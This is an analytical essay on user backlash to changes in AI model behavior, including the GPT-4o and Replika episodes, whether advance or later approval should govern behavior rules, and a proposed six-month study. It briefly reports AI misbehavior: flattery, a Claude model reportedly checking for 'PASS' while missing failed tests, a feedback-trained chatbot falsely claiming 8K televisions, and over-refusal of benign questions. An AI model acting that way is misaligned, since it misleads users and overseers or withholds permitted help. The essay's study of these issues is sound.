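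OpenAI made some of the changes people disliked on purpose. It had listed a reduction in "unhealthy" emotional reliance on the model as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, so users who missed GPT-4o's warmth may have been objecting to something close to a new behavior rule. But GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways. It used a "router" to choose between stronger and weaker models for each request, and Fortune (2025) reports that many people blamed the router for disappointing answers. A person who got a curt reply in August could not easily tell whether OpenAI had made the model less flattering or the router had picked a weaker one.

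Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* notes that a large proportion of users instead praised GPT-5 as more professional and capable.

### Rerouting sensitive conversations

Subscribers who got GPT-4o back soon found that their messages didn't always go to it. In early September, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a different kind of model, regardless of which one the user had picked. The Decoder reports that the company first presented this as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress". Later that month, users noticed their conversations changing models. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Turley explained that when a conversation turned to "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch to a model that would handle them with extra care. It switched one message at a time and would tell users which model was answering only if they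 asked.

Subscribers could not turn the switching off. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater".

This part of the GPT-4o dispute most resembles a revolt against a behavior rule. A survey might describe the rule as "take extra care when a user is distressed", and most people would probably agree with it. They might not picture that, in practice, a man telling GPT-4o about his father's funeral could suddenly get a reply in a different voice. The view that people approve of descriptions rather than behavior would explain his anger well, but so would the fact that he had paid to choose a model and OpenAI had overruled him without telling him.

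### The retirement of GPT-4o

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It had earlier promised users "plenty of notice" and gave them 15 days. The company explained that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1 percent figure makes the model's supporters look fewer than they were. If OpenAI was counting against the roughly 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week in August 2025, 0.1 percent is about 700,000 people. Most users also couldn't choose GPT-4o, which had returned only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) confirms. If 5 percent of users were subscribers, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of the people who could choose it.

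Even 2 percent is a small share, but users had not simply got used to GPT-5 the way Stockholm's residents came to accept the congestion charge. OpenAI said in its announcement that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had better personalities and let users adjust their warmth and enthusiasm. Some of the August protesters may have moved to the newer models because OpenAI had given them part of what they wanted. Others may have left ChatGPT and so would no longer count as users.

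Newer models didn't necessarily last long either. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, less than a month after it removed GPT-4o.

### Five things a protest can express

A user who writes "Bring back 4o" the day after GPT-5 replaces it may dislike the new model's rule against flattery, but there are other possible explanations. The user may miss a familiar voice, like the roughly 200 people who held a mock funeral in San Francisco that same month for Claude 3, a family of Anthropic models. The user may mind most that nobody offered a choice, or may find that GPT-5 does their work badly. The user may also be one of a few people who post so often that they seem like many more.

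These explanations can all be true at once, but only a dislike of the rule counts directly against it. The table lists evidence that would point to each.

| What a protest may express | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Dislike of the new rule | New users who never had the old model object too |
| Loss of something familiar | Long-standing users object even to improvements, and their objections fade |
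| Loss of choice | Objections stop once people can choose, even if few choose the old model |
| Worse performance | The new model makes more mistakes on the same tasks |
| A small, loud group | A random sample of users is much less angry than the posts suggest |

OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o was a rough test of whether the loss of choice was users' main grievance. If so, the protests should have died down once subscribers could pick the model again. They continued, and surged again when OpenAI changed something. But the rerouting soon made the restored choice unreliable, so users still had reason to complain about a loss of choice.

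### What the #keep4o posts contain

Researchers have mostly studied the revolt by reading what protesters wrote on X, where many used the hashtag #keep4o. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected the 1,482 English-language posts that 381 accounts made with the hashtag from August 6 to 14, 2025.

Lai sorted people's attachment to GPT-4o into two broad kinds. About 13 percent of posts expressed "instrumental dependency", such as relying on the model for creative work, and about 27 percent expressed "relational attachment", such as treating it as a friend. Six percent expressed both, and many expressed neither. The distinction between the two kinds is unclear because the study's codebook puts "parasocial bonding", a one-sided emotional connection, under instrumental dependency.

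The study's best-known finding is about lost choice. Lai used lists of words and phrases to find posts that described a loss of choice and posts that protested in terms of rights, such as consent or having a say.

| How the post described the loss of choice | Posts | Share using the language of rights |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all, or only by implication | 1,410 | 14.9% |
| Said that OpenAI had removed a choice | 41 | 14.6% |
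| Said that OpenAI had forced or imposed the change | 31 | 51.6% |

Grief and talk of friendship showed no such pattern. Lai concludes that taking away users' choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest about rights.

The evidence for this is thin. The jump to 51.6 percent comes from 16 posts out of 31. At the rate in the other groups, about 5 of the 31 would have used the language of rights, so the finding depends on roughly 11 extra posts. Those may not come from 11 people, because the ten busiest accounts wrote 28 percent of all the posts. Someone who writes that a company "forced" a change on them is also likely to mention rights in the same post, whatever made them angry. Lai acknowledges that the study found an association, not a cause, and calls the jump suggestive.

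In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from August 8 and 9, nearly all from X, and sorted them into six categories. Emotional attachment was the main theme of 78 percent of the Japanese posts and 38 percent of the English ones. The English posts included more insults, more criticism of OpenAI's decisions, and many jokes that fit no category. Only five English posts and one Japanese post compared the models' performance.

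Naito attributes the gap to culture, arguing that Japanese users tend to see themselves more in terms of their relationships. That may be right, but different kinds of people may also use X in the two countries, or they may have seen different posts before writing their own. His method also favored attachment over other explanations, because he put ambiguous posts in the category with the stronger emotion and had no category for loss of choice. For example, he counted one Japanese post only as attachment, although its author both described crying all morning and asked OpenAI to let people choose the earlier model again.

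He deliberately stopped after two days because OpenAI was changing GPT-5 without announcing it, and he could not have known whether later posts reflected a change in opinion or a change in the model.

In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the hashtag for eight months, until the end of March 2026. Wu collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute, to classify them. About 40 percent of the posts with enough text to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. The table shows the most common reasons, and a post could have two.

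| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship | 37% |
| The way GPT-4o wrote and responded | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No adequate replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal support and a shared history of work | 11% |

No single explanation dominates, and Wu's categories don't match the five explanations neatly. Someone who says there is "no adequate replacement" may mean that GPT-5 makes mistakes, that it is too cold, or just that it is different.

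Wu's data are more useful on the rerouting. In 21 percent of the posts that contained a demand, users wanted OpenAI to stop interfering with how the model behaved, through rerouting, safety measures or other restrictions. They often complained that the alternatives were inadequate (39 percent of these posts) or mentioned the quality and style of replies (30 percent). Only 15 percent mentioned users' rights. So many of these users seem to have disliked the replies they got, as well as the way OpenAI had imposed them. This is the best sign in the three studies that some protesters objected to a behavior itself, but it is tentative. Wu has so far checked the accuracy of the sorting on a sample of 200 posts, and only for the reasons people gave, not for their demands.

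A bigger problem with all three studies is that people who were happy with GPT-5 had little reason to post under #keep4o, so the posts can't show how common the protesters' opinions were. Altman told reporters that "a very small percentage" of users had such relationships with a model, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. He had a reason to play the problem down, but the posts are consistent with his claim. Wu found that posting peaked in February 2026, when OpenAI says only 0.1 percent of users were choosing GPT-4o each day.

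The posts also can't show whether the protesters were right about the newer models, which many called cold or robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this and concluded that the models' empathy had not changed. If that is correct, some protesters may have missed GPT-4o's familiar manner and experienced its absence as a lack of warmth.

### When a companion changes

Experiments can separate some of these explanations. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School has studied AI companions, chatbots that companies sell as friends or partners. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) starts from a real user revolt.

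In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika, a popular companion app, to stop processing Italians' data, partly because minors could reach sexual content. Replika then removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere without telling them. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered "let's change the subject". In late March, the company let people who had joined before February restore the old behavior.

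De Freitas and colleagues analyzed 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. Three posts mentioned refunds before the change, and 321 did afterwards. The share of negative posts had not risen at the same time a year earlier, and it did not rise after a different Replika update that June, so the change was almost certainly the cause. Two of the researchers also read 100 posts that software had labeled sad. In 40 of them, the writer was sad about losing their companion altogether.

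This revolt was closer to a protest against a specific behavior rule than #keep4o was, because Replika had mainly stopped its companions from doing one thing. But users also lost a familiar partner and a feature they had paid for on the same day, and they had no say in the change.

To separate these, the researchers asked 320 people who used AI companions to imagine an update. Some imagined that their companion had become cold and rejected them, and others imagined that nothing had changed. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the original version. The table shows how much they expected to mourn, on a scale from 0 to 100.

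| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion becomes cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

People expected to mourn a companion that had turned cold about 12 points less if they had the option to go back to the old one. They still expected to mourn far more than people whose companion had stayed the same. Having a choice probably accounts for less than the full 12 points, because the option also lets people get their old companion back.

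In another experiment, 302 companion users imagined either no change or one of two improvements. Some read that their companion had become much better at understanding language. They agreed that this made it more capable, but still expected to mourn more than people whose companion hadn't changed (an average of 21.4 against 13.9). Others read that it could now talk to thousands of people at once and was deeply in love with more than 600 of them, and their average was 40.0. Worse performance therefore can't be the only reason people feel a loss when a companion changes.

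These participants were predicting how they would feel, and people often overestimate how much an event will upset them. They were also companion users, who probably care more about a chatbot's personality than people who use ChatGPT for spreadsheets. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) compares Reddit posts about Replika's change with posts about the switch to GPT-5. Both changes led to a backlash, but Replika's users expressed more sadness and more often described a total loss of the companion they had known. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as someone they were attached to were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to want the old version back.

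De Freitas and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of losing something familiar from the effects of losing choice and getting worse performance, but they do not separate it from dislike of the new rule. The cold companion was both unfamiliar and unpleasant, and people would not choose a companion that rejects them even if they had never known it to be kind.

### Complaints in 2026

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has faced user complaints about new models. In July 2026, Grush (2026) wrote in *I used to love Claude* that the company's latest models often misread his questions as more sinister than he intended. If he is right, the models were probably applying a rule against dangerous requests too broadly, and he might still support the rule itself.

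In September, The AI Downside's *'Absolutely Horrendous'* (2026) collected complaints from the forum Hacker News about several new releases, including Claude Fable 5.1. Some people objected to tighter usage limits or a missing feature. One said a Claude Opus model had searched test results for the word "PASS" and overlooked the failed tests. Other users defended the new models. The complaints were mainly about performance and value for money rather than warmth or flattery. However, the website exists to document AI's faults, so its selection can't show what most users thought.

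### Comparing the two revolts

| | April 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | GPT-4o became more flattering | GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o |
| Relation to the rule against flattery | Broke it | Probably followed it more closely |
| What protesters wanted | Less flattery | The return of a warmer model |
| Could users keep the old version? | No | Not at first |
| When OpenAI began to back down | Three days after the rollout began | Three days after the launch |

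People had liked a flattering model in a short test, but in April that liking did not carry over to wider use. In August, people resisted losing a model they had used for up to 15 months. Defenders of rules against flattery can cite the first revolt, and critics can cite the second.

But the two revolts may have involved different people. With hundreds of millions of users, ChatGPT could easily have had one large group that hated flattery and another that loved GPT-4o. Turley said the Reddit comments showed how polarized users were, according to Futurism's *What Obsession?*. Nobody has checked how many people joined both revolts.

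The same user could have joined both the April and August revolts without contradicting herself, because the GPT-4o that people wanted back in August was not the version OpenAI had withdrawn in April. If she liked GPT-4o's warmth, she might have found the April update's praise insincere and GPT-5 too cold. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues varied flattery separately from tone, but OpenAI changed the whole model at once.

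Neither revolt shows whether people who had approved a rule in advance changed their minds. In April, users were reacting to a model that broke the rule against flattery, so they weren't living under it. In August, users got a model that probably followed the rule better, but nobody had recorded what the protesters thought of the rule beforehand, and few of their posts mention a rule. OpenAI published its survey on the Model Spec that month but did not connect participants' answers with their reactions to GPT-5.

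The size of a revolt doesn't show what share of a rule's early supporters still approve of it. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and 800,000 of them approve of a rule against flattery before it takes effect. The company starts enforcing it, and 1,000 people protest. Even if all the protesters were former supporters, 99.9 percent of the early supporters could still approve. But another 300,000 might also have turned against the rule and said nothing, perhaps because they didn't care enough to post or didn't know that a rule was behind the change. In that case only about 62 percent would still approve, and the protest would look the same.

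## Which approval should count when earlier and later judgments differ

Suppose a company asked the same users twice and found that a third of a rule's early supporters had turned against it. The company would still have to decide which answer to act on, because people who change their minds may have been wrong the first time or the second.

A man about to move to a new city for work might approve, in a survey, of the rule "do not encourage dependence on the assistant." During a lonely week that November, he talks to his assistant every evening. It keeps him company, but it also suggests phoning his sister and asks about a running club he once mentioned. He resents the suggestions and wants the rule gone. A year later he has friends at the club and is glad of the rule.

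### Holding people to what they approved in advance

The best argument for acting on his survey answer is that people can sensibly protect themselves from temptations they see coming, which philosophers call precommitment. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song is deadly to sailors. He blocks his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release.

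Jon Elster's chapter *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), from his book *Ulysses Unbound*, gives several reasons people restrict their own choices, including passion and possible changes in their preferences. They can remove an option, make it costly or slow to get, or avoid learning that it exists. A company could restrict users' choices in similar ways by not letting them turn off the dependence rule, making them wait a day for the change to take effect, or never mentioning that a clingier assistant is possible.

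Some people with bipolar disorder want doctors to follow their earlier wishes over their later ones. A self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, instructs doctors to overrule the patient's refusal of treatment during a future severe episode. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyzed written answers from 565 people in Britain with the condition. Of these, 463 (82 percent) supported the directives, and most supporters explained that their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. One wrote that "it is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon."

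Only about 6 percent of the people invited completed a questionnaire, so the true level of support may differ. More importantly, most respondents knew what they were committing themselves to, since 62 percent had been in hospital for their mental health at least once. People who answer surveys about AI rules often lack such experience. The man's survey answer would deserve much more weight if he had already spent a lonely winter with an assistant that encouraged him to rely on it.

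Advance approval may also be fairer, because people who don't yet know whom a rule will burden can't tilt it in their own favor. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own place in society. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested this idea in five studies with 2,508 participants. People who didn't know their own position more often chose principles for AI that put the worst-off first, and more often endorsed such principles on reflection. Concern for fairness explained the difference better than politics or attitudes to risk. But an ordinary survey only partly hides people's positions from them, since someone with a large family nearby can guess that a rule about dependence will rarely get in their way.

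The main objection is that advance approval often binds people who never gave it. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to the same book, Elster (2000) recalls the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that people in politics only ever try to bind others, not themselves. Elster thinks this is overstated, but closer to the truth than his own earlier view of constitutions as self-binding. He notes that even Ulysses constrained others as well as himself, by putting wax in his rowers' ears. The 1,002 Americans who voted on a constitution for Huang and colleagues also chose rules for a model that other people might use. If a user never approved of the dependence rule, a company that applies it to them is not enforcing a commitment they made.

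Even someone who did approve may be entitled to change his mind. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* notes that these contracts would usually apply when the patient is probably still legally competent, and the man in the example isn't even ill. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The company has a survey answer and a guess about what loneliness does to people, which is weaker evidence than the goddess's warning Ulysses had about the Sirens.

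### Letting people choose as they go

If what people choose during use should count, the company should do what the man wants in November. He knows what his evenings are like and whether talking to his sister comforts him. Nobody at the company knows this, and he didn't know it when he answered the survey. He can also leave, which gives the company a reason to listen.

OpenAI makes a related argument for letting users change most of the Model Spec's rules. It says that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." Users can change the tone of replies just by the way they talk, but they have to ask explicitly before the model departs from truthfulness or objectivity, because OpenAI doesn't want those standards to shift with the tone of a conversation.

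A rule against encouraging dependence matters most when someone is lonely enough to become dependent. If the rule lapses whenever a lonely person objects, it will mainly restrain the assistant with people who don't need it. Looking at whether people leave doesn't help much either, because someone who depends on an assistant is probably the least likely to cancel it.

A delay would answer part of this objection. If the man switched the rule off at midnight on Monday and the change took effect on Tuesday evening, he would have until then to reconsider. The choice would still be his, but he would not have to make it at the worst moment of the week.

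### Waiting for later approval

The case for later approval is that nobody can properly judge a rule without having lived under it. L. A. Paul makes the general argument in her *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019), using the choice of whether to become a vampire. You could interview any number of vampires and still not know what being one is like. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something that no description could and also permanently changes what they care about. Her main real-life example is having a first child. People who try to decide by imagining life as a parent lack the information they most need and don't know what they will care about afterwards.

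Few AI behavior rules are transformative in this sense. Paul accepts that many new experiences are minor or easy to undo, so people can try them. A month with an assistant is usually one of these. But her point about descriptions applies to smaller experiences too, since a line in a survey can't convey how it feels to be lonely and have an assistant mention your sister.

Her critics doubt that people know so little about even the big choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, some argue that a person who has helped raise a much younger sibling already knows something about being a parent. Others imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience but can't describe it, and it seems reasonable to look because of their reports. A company could similarly tell new users how many earlier users were glad of a rule after a year.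 This would help new users only if they resembled the earlier ones, and they might not know whether they did.

Earlier users' judgments may also be unreliable. Paul wonders whether Dracula's kiss distorts the desires of the people he turns into vampires. Adaptive preferences raise the same doubt about long-term users of AI, whose desires may have changed to fit what they are used to.

AI researchers have tried building hindsight into training. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its replies. Someone who rates shopping advice before buying anything has to guess how the purchase will turn out, so a chatbot can earn a higher rating by making that guess too optimistic.

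In their alternative, the chatbot gives its advice, the customer decides what to buy, and another AI model simulates what happens next. The evaluator sees that outcome before rating the advice. The simulation is separate from the chatbot's claims, so overselling a television can't improve how it performs in the simulation. Language models simulated both the customers and the evaluators during training.

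The team then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask a chatbot about the products because the shop's list hid their features. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Finally, buyers could keep or return the product, and the researchers used their decision to measure regret.

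| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that served people better. In one simulation, a model trained on immediate feedback claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

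This strongly supports waiting until people know the facts, but it covers only the easiest kind of hindsight. Participants learned one fact within minutes and judged it against a requirement the researchers had given them, so their standards had no time to change. To apply the method to the dependence rule, a model would have to simulate a year of someone's friendships. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with many stages will need more elaborate simulations.

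The philosopher Elizabeth Harman raises a deeper objection in *“I'll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning* (2009). She imagines a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby and correctly predicts that she will love the child and be glad she had it. It would still be better for the girl to wait. If she waits, she can expect to be glad of that too, so her future gladness can't show that either choice is right.

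Harman's objection applies even when nothing has distorted a person's judgment. The young mother's love is reasonable, and she isn't mistaken about anything. The man's gladness could be equally reasonable and still prove little, because under the opposite rule he might have spent the year in long conversations with his assistant and been glad of those.

### Asking what people would endorse on reflection

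The man answered the survey without experience of the rule, objected to it while he was miserable, and approved of it after a year that the rule had helped to shape. Endorsement on reflection is the judgment he would reach if he knew the relevant facts and had time to think about them calmly. It is meant to avoid all three problems.

Anthropic applies this standard to dependence. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) accepts a person's reliance on Claude if it is the kind they "would endorse on reflection." For example, a user who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. The assistant in the example did roughly this when it mentioned the sister.

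During a conversation, Claude determines what someone would endorse from what the person has said and what it can reasonably infer, and Anthropic trains it to make those inferences. The constitution includes some safeguards. A person's stated wish to improve their own skills counts as evidence against letting them rely on Claude for everything, and Askell and colleagues warn against paternalism and moralizing. They also suggest drawing on humanity's "accumulated wisdom" about what makes someone a positive presence in another person's life. Fostering isolation and lecturing people both fail that standard, and the man could accuse the assistant of lecturing him while it was trying to avoid fostering his isolation.

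A company could claim that its users endorse whatever it already wanted to do, and the man can't easily disprove a claim about what a calmer version of himself would say. Asking him when he is calm would help guard against this. So would a test from *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), which draws on Rawls and proposes that principles for AI should be stable, meaning that people go on endorsing them after seeing them put into practice. A company that accepted this test would have to check whether its users still endorsed its principles once they were in use.

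OpenAI's process for revising the Model Spec provides some of that checking. OpenAI's usual reasons for updating the document include public feedback and problems in the models' behavior, and it wants the document to change as it learns without becoming "an unstable moving target." OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports that some changes in the February 2025 version also came from early findings in pilot studies, in which around 1,000 people reviewed the models' behavior and the proposed rules.

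The two approaches are compatible because Anthropic's sentence guides a model during a conversation, while OpenAI's process changes the rules between versions. Anthropic also expects to keep revising its constitution. But revising in response to feedback doesn't settle whose feedback should count, or from when. The man is likely to complain during his lonely week. A year later, when he is glad of the rule, he has little reason to tell the company, so unless someone asks him, the record will contain only his complaint. At OpenAI, staff from across the company approve the final changes, so they also decide how much that complaint matters.

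### The lonely week with two endings

Suppose instead that the man still resents the rule after a year. The table shows what the company should do about the rule in his case, depending on which judgment it treats as decisive.

| Judgment that decides | He is glad a year later | He still resents it |
|---|---|---|
| Advance approval | Keep the rule | Keep the rule |
| In-use choice | Drop it | Drop it |
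| Later approval | Keep it | Drop it |
| Endorsement on reflection | Probably keep it | Depends on why he resents it |

Advance approval and in-use choice each give the same answer however the year turns out. This makes them easy to apply, but neither reflects what happened to him. Later approval does depend on the outcome, but the company has to decide in November, before anyone knows what it will be.

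Both outcomes are common among people admitted to psychiatric hospitals against their will, a much harsher setting. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* reports interviews with 1,353 such patients in ten European countries. Three months after admission, 62.6 percent approved of it and 37.4 percent disapproved. Patients whom staff had forcibly medicated were somewhat less likely to approve (57.7 percent, against 64.6 percent of the others), so how people are treated under a rule may affect their later opinion of it. If users of an assistant divided the same way, most would be glad of the dependence rule, but more than a third would have been right to predict that they wouldn't be. That would be a reason to make the rule a default and let people turn it off after a delay.

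If the approval that counts is the one people give on reflection, the man's reasons matter. He may have already been phoning his sister every day, in which case the assistant applied a sensible rule clumsily and he might still endorse the rule. Or the running club may not have worked out, and the assistant may have kept pointing him towards company he didn't have throughout a hard year. He could then still reject the rule after careful thought.

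It is tempting to let all his judgments count. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, would give a weight to each of a person's past, present and future selves and add up what they value. Suppose the man's opinion of the rule is +2 in the survey, −4 in the lonely week and +3 a year later. With equal weights, the total is:

2 − 4 + 3 = +1

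The company should therefore keep the rule. If he still resents the rule and rates it −3, the total is −5 and the rule should go. But if the lonely week counts double because that is when the rule affects him most, the total is −3 even if he ends up approving of the rule. The company would have to choose the weights, and its choice can decide the result. Paul objects that this method treats a person's future selves like other people. The method also assumes that a −4 in November means the same as a −4 a year later.

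### Rules that protect other people

Suppose the man also asks his assistant to find out where his former partner now lives, and it refuses. He might object to the rule behind the refusal before, during and after it, even on careful reflection, but his objections would not make her any safer. She may never have used the assistant, so a survey of its users would not include her, and even a million users who agreed with him could not consent on her behalf.

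Users' approval alone therefore can't justify keeping or dropping such a rule. Users also have reason to want exemptions for themselves, as in the driverless-car dilemma. A survey of the whole public would include more of the people at risk, but the majority could still outvote them. The company has to show what harm the rule prevents, how likely that harm is, and how much the rule burdens everyone else.

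Both companies limit users' control for this kind of reason. OpenAI's hard rules, which users can't override, mostly forbid behavior that could contribute to catastrophes, direct physical harm or lawbreaking. Askell and colleagues want Claude to also consider people outside the conversation. When it negotiates for someone, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

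The veil of ignorance is more useful here than in the man's own case. Researchers could ask people to choose a rule about finding addresses without knowing whether they would be searching or hiding. They would then at least consider both positions.

Users' opinions still matter for these rules, because users bear much of the burden. If the assistant also refuses to help people find a lost relative or deliver legal papers, their complaints may be the first sign that the rule is too broad. The company can then narrow the rule and still refuse to give the man the address.

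Many rules protect both the user and someone else. If the man's assistant had encouraged him to depend on it, he might have stopped phoning his sister. She would have lost those calls too, and nobody asked her about the rule.

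## What study would settle the question

A company needs to know how its users' judgments change before it can decide which ones to act on. Existing methods could measure this. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots, 1,820 people kept talking to an assigned chatbot until the last day. A study of approval would also need to ask people about a rule before and after they lived with it, and to include a group whose chatbot changed in a way unrelated to the rule.

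### The design

The study would start by surveying people about three rules: "do not flatter", "ask before deleting files" and "decline dangerous requests". The flattery rule mainly affects the user's comfort, the file rule has benefits the user can see, and the rule on dangerous requests mostly protects other people.

Participants would first read each rule and say whether they approve of it or object to it. They would then see pairs of sample replies, one that follows the rule and one that doesn't, and say which an assistant should give. Finally, they would predict how they would feel after months with an assistant that follows the rule. A week later, before using any assistant, they would answer the whole survey again. The repeat would show how often people change their answers for no particular reason.

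Everyone would then get an assistant to use for six months in place of their usual one. The researchers would randomly assign each person to one rule and one of four groups. For the flattery rule, the groups would be:

| Group | Months 1 and 2 | Months 3 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | No flattery | No flattery |
| Switch | Ordinary flattery | No flattery |
| Style-only | Ordinary flattery | Ordinary flattery in a new style |
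| Unchanged | Ordinary flattery | Ordinary flattery |

Participants would judge all three rules again at the end of month 2, a week into month 3, at the end of month 4, in the middle of month 6, and after a month without the assistant. The month 6 survey would be held mid-month because, in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's sadness about their conversations ending rose mostly in the final week, and that sadness could affect their opinion of the assistant's rules.

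### What the comparisons isolate

Suppose 80 percent of each group approves of "do not flatter" at the start. The invented figures below show approval in month 6.

| Group | Still or newly approve | Gap from the unchanged group |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78% | – |
| From the start | 74% | 4 points |
| Style-only | 73% | 5 points |
| Switch | 62% | 16 points |

The style-only group is needed to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of a change in style. People in that group got as much flattery as ever, but their approval still ended up 5 points lower. Presumably some of them disliked the new style and rated the rules lower in the survey because of it. If the change annoyed the switch group equally, it accounts for 5 of that group's 16 points, and the rule accounts for the other 11.

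The from-the-start group lived under the same rule but never had a flattering assistant taken away during the study, and its approval was only 4 points lower than the unchanged group's. The other 7 of those 11 points probably come from people missing flattery they had been getting. This assumes that the effects simply add up. It also understates how much people miss flattery, because most participants would have used ordinary chatbots before the study.

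The protests over GPT-4o were hard to interpret because users lost a familiar model, a choice and some flattery at once. The style-only group would separate the loss of a familiar model from the loss of flattery, but only if its change is as noticeable as the rule change and leaves the amount of flattery the same. A warmer or colder voice would not work, because when Kirk and colleagues adjusted their model from its coldest setting to its warmest, its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37 to 89 percent. Changing the layout, vocabulary and sentence length would be safer. Before the study, the researchers could show other people conversations from before and after each switch, and adjust the style until both changes seemed equally large.

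### What each view predicts

| View | When opinions should change | Most telling result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval is a poor forecast of experience | During use | The people who change their minds are those whose feelings differ most from their predictions |
| People come to accept rules they live under | After the rule takes effect, mainly among objectors | Approval rises in the from-the-start and switch groups but not in the others |
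| People approve descriptions | On seeing the sample replies | Early judgments of the replies predict later approval much better than early judgments of the words |
| Using AI changes people's standards | Gradually, in every group | Each group comes to prefer the behavior it is used to, and the preference weakens during the break |

The unchanged group is the best test of the fourth view. Its members never experience the rule, so they learn nothing that could correct a bad forecast. If they still turn against "do not flatter", six months of flattery is a likely reason. If they don't, the view could still be right, because years of earlier chatbot use may already have changed their standards.

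The timing of any rise in approval would help separate two kinds of acceptance. If people rationalize a rule because they are stuck with it, approval should jump within a week of the switch, whatever the rule does. If they come to approve of a rule because they see its benefits, approval should rise later, and the file rule should gain the most approval among people whose files it saved.

Each view may be right about a different rule. For instance, people might come to accept being asked about their files but never get used to an assistant that doesn't praise them.

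### How many people it would take

Suppose the switch group has 1,000 people and produces the same table as the example at the beginning: 800 approve in advance, 120 of them later withdraw their approval, and 80 of the 200 objectors come to approve. The usual way to check whether support has really fallen is McNemar's test. It uses only the 200 people who changed their answers, because the other 800 have no effect on the difference between the two totals. If there were no real movement either way, the 200 should split about evenly, like coin tosses. The test measures how far they are from an even split:

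(120 − 80)² / (120 + 80) = 1,600 / 200 = 8

Chance alone would produce a result above 3.84, the usual cut-off, about one time in 20, and a result of 8 or more about one time in 200. A result of 8 is therefore clear evidence of a net fall in support.

With 250 people in the same proportions, 30 withdraw their approval and 20 gain it:

(30 − 20)² / (30 + 20) = 100 / 50 = 2

The smaller study is inconclusive because chance would produce a result at least this large about one time in six. It does not show that opinion held steady, since the fall is 4 points in both studies.

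The test has several versions, which can lead to different conclusions. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give the example of 161 cancer patients, of whom 16 changed in one direction after a treatment and 6 in the other. The version above gives a probability of 0.033, below the usual cut-off of 0.05, while the "exact" version gives 0.053. Fagerland and colleagues recommend against the exact version and against a common adjustment called the continuity correction, because both miss real changes too often.

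Opposite changes of mind cancel out in McNemar's test, as they do in the totals, so researchers should also report the survival rate. To show that the rule caused the fall, they also need to compare groups, which the test doesn't do. Suppose 85 percent of early supporters in the switch group still approve, compared with 92 percent in the style-only group. With 800 early supporters in each group, the margin of error on that 7-point gap is about 3 points. With 200 in each, it is about 6, and the gap is barely distinguishable from zero.

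Testing three rules, each with four groups of 1,000 people, would need 12,000 participants. Sharing one unchanged group across the rules would reduce that to 10,000, about five times as many as Kirk and colleagues enrolled in their month-long trial. This study would also last much longer.

### When the people who dislike a rule leave

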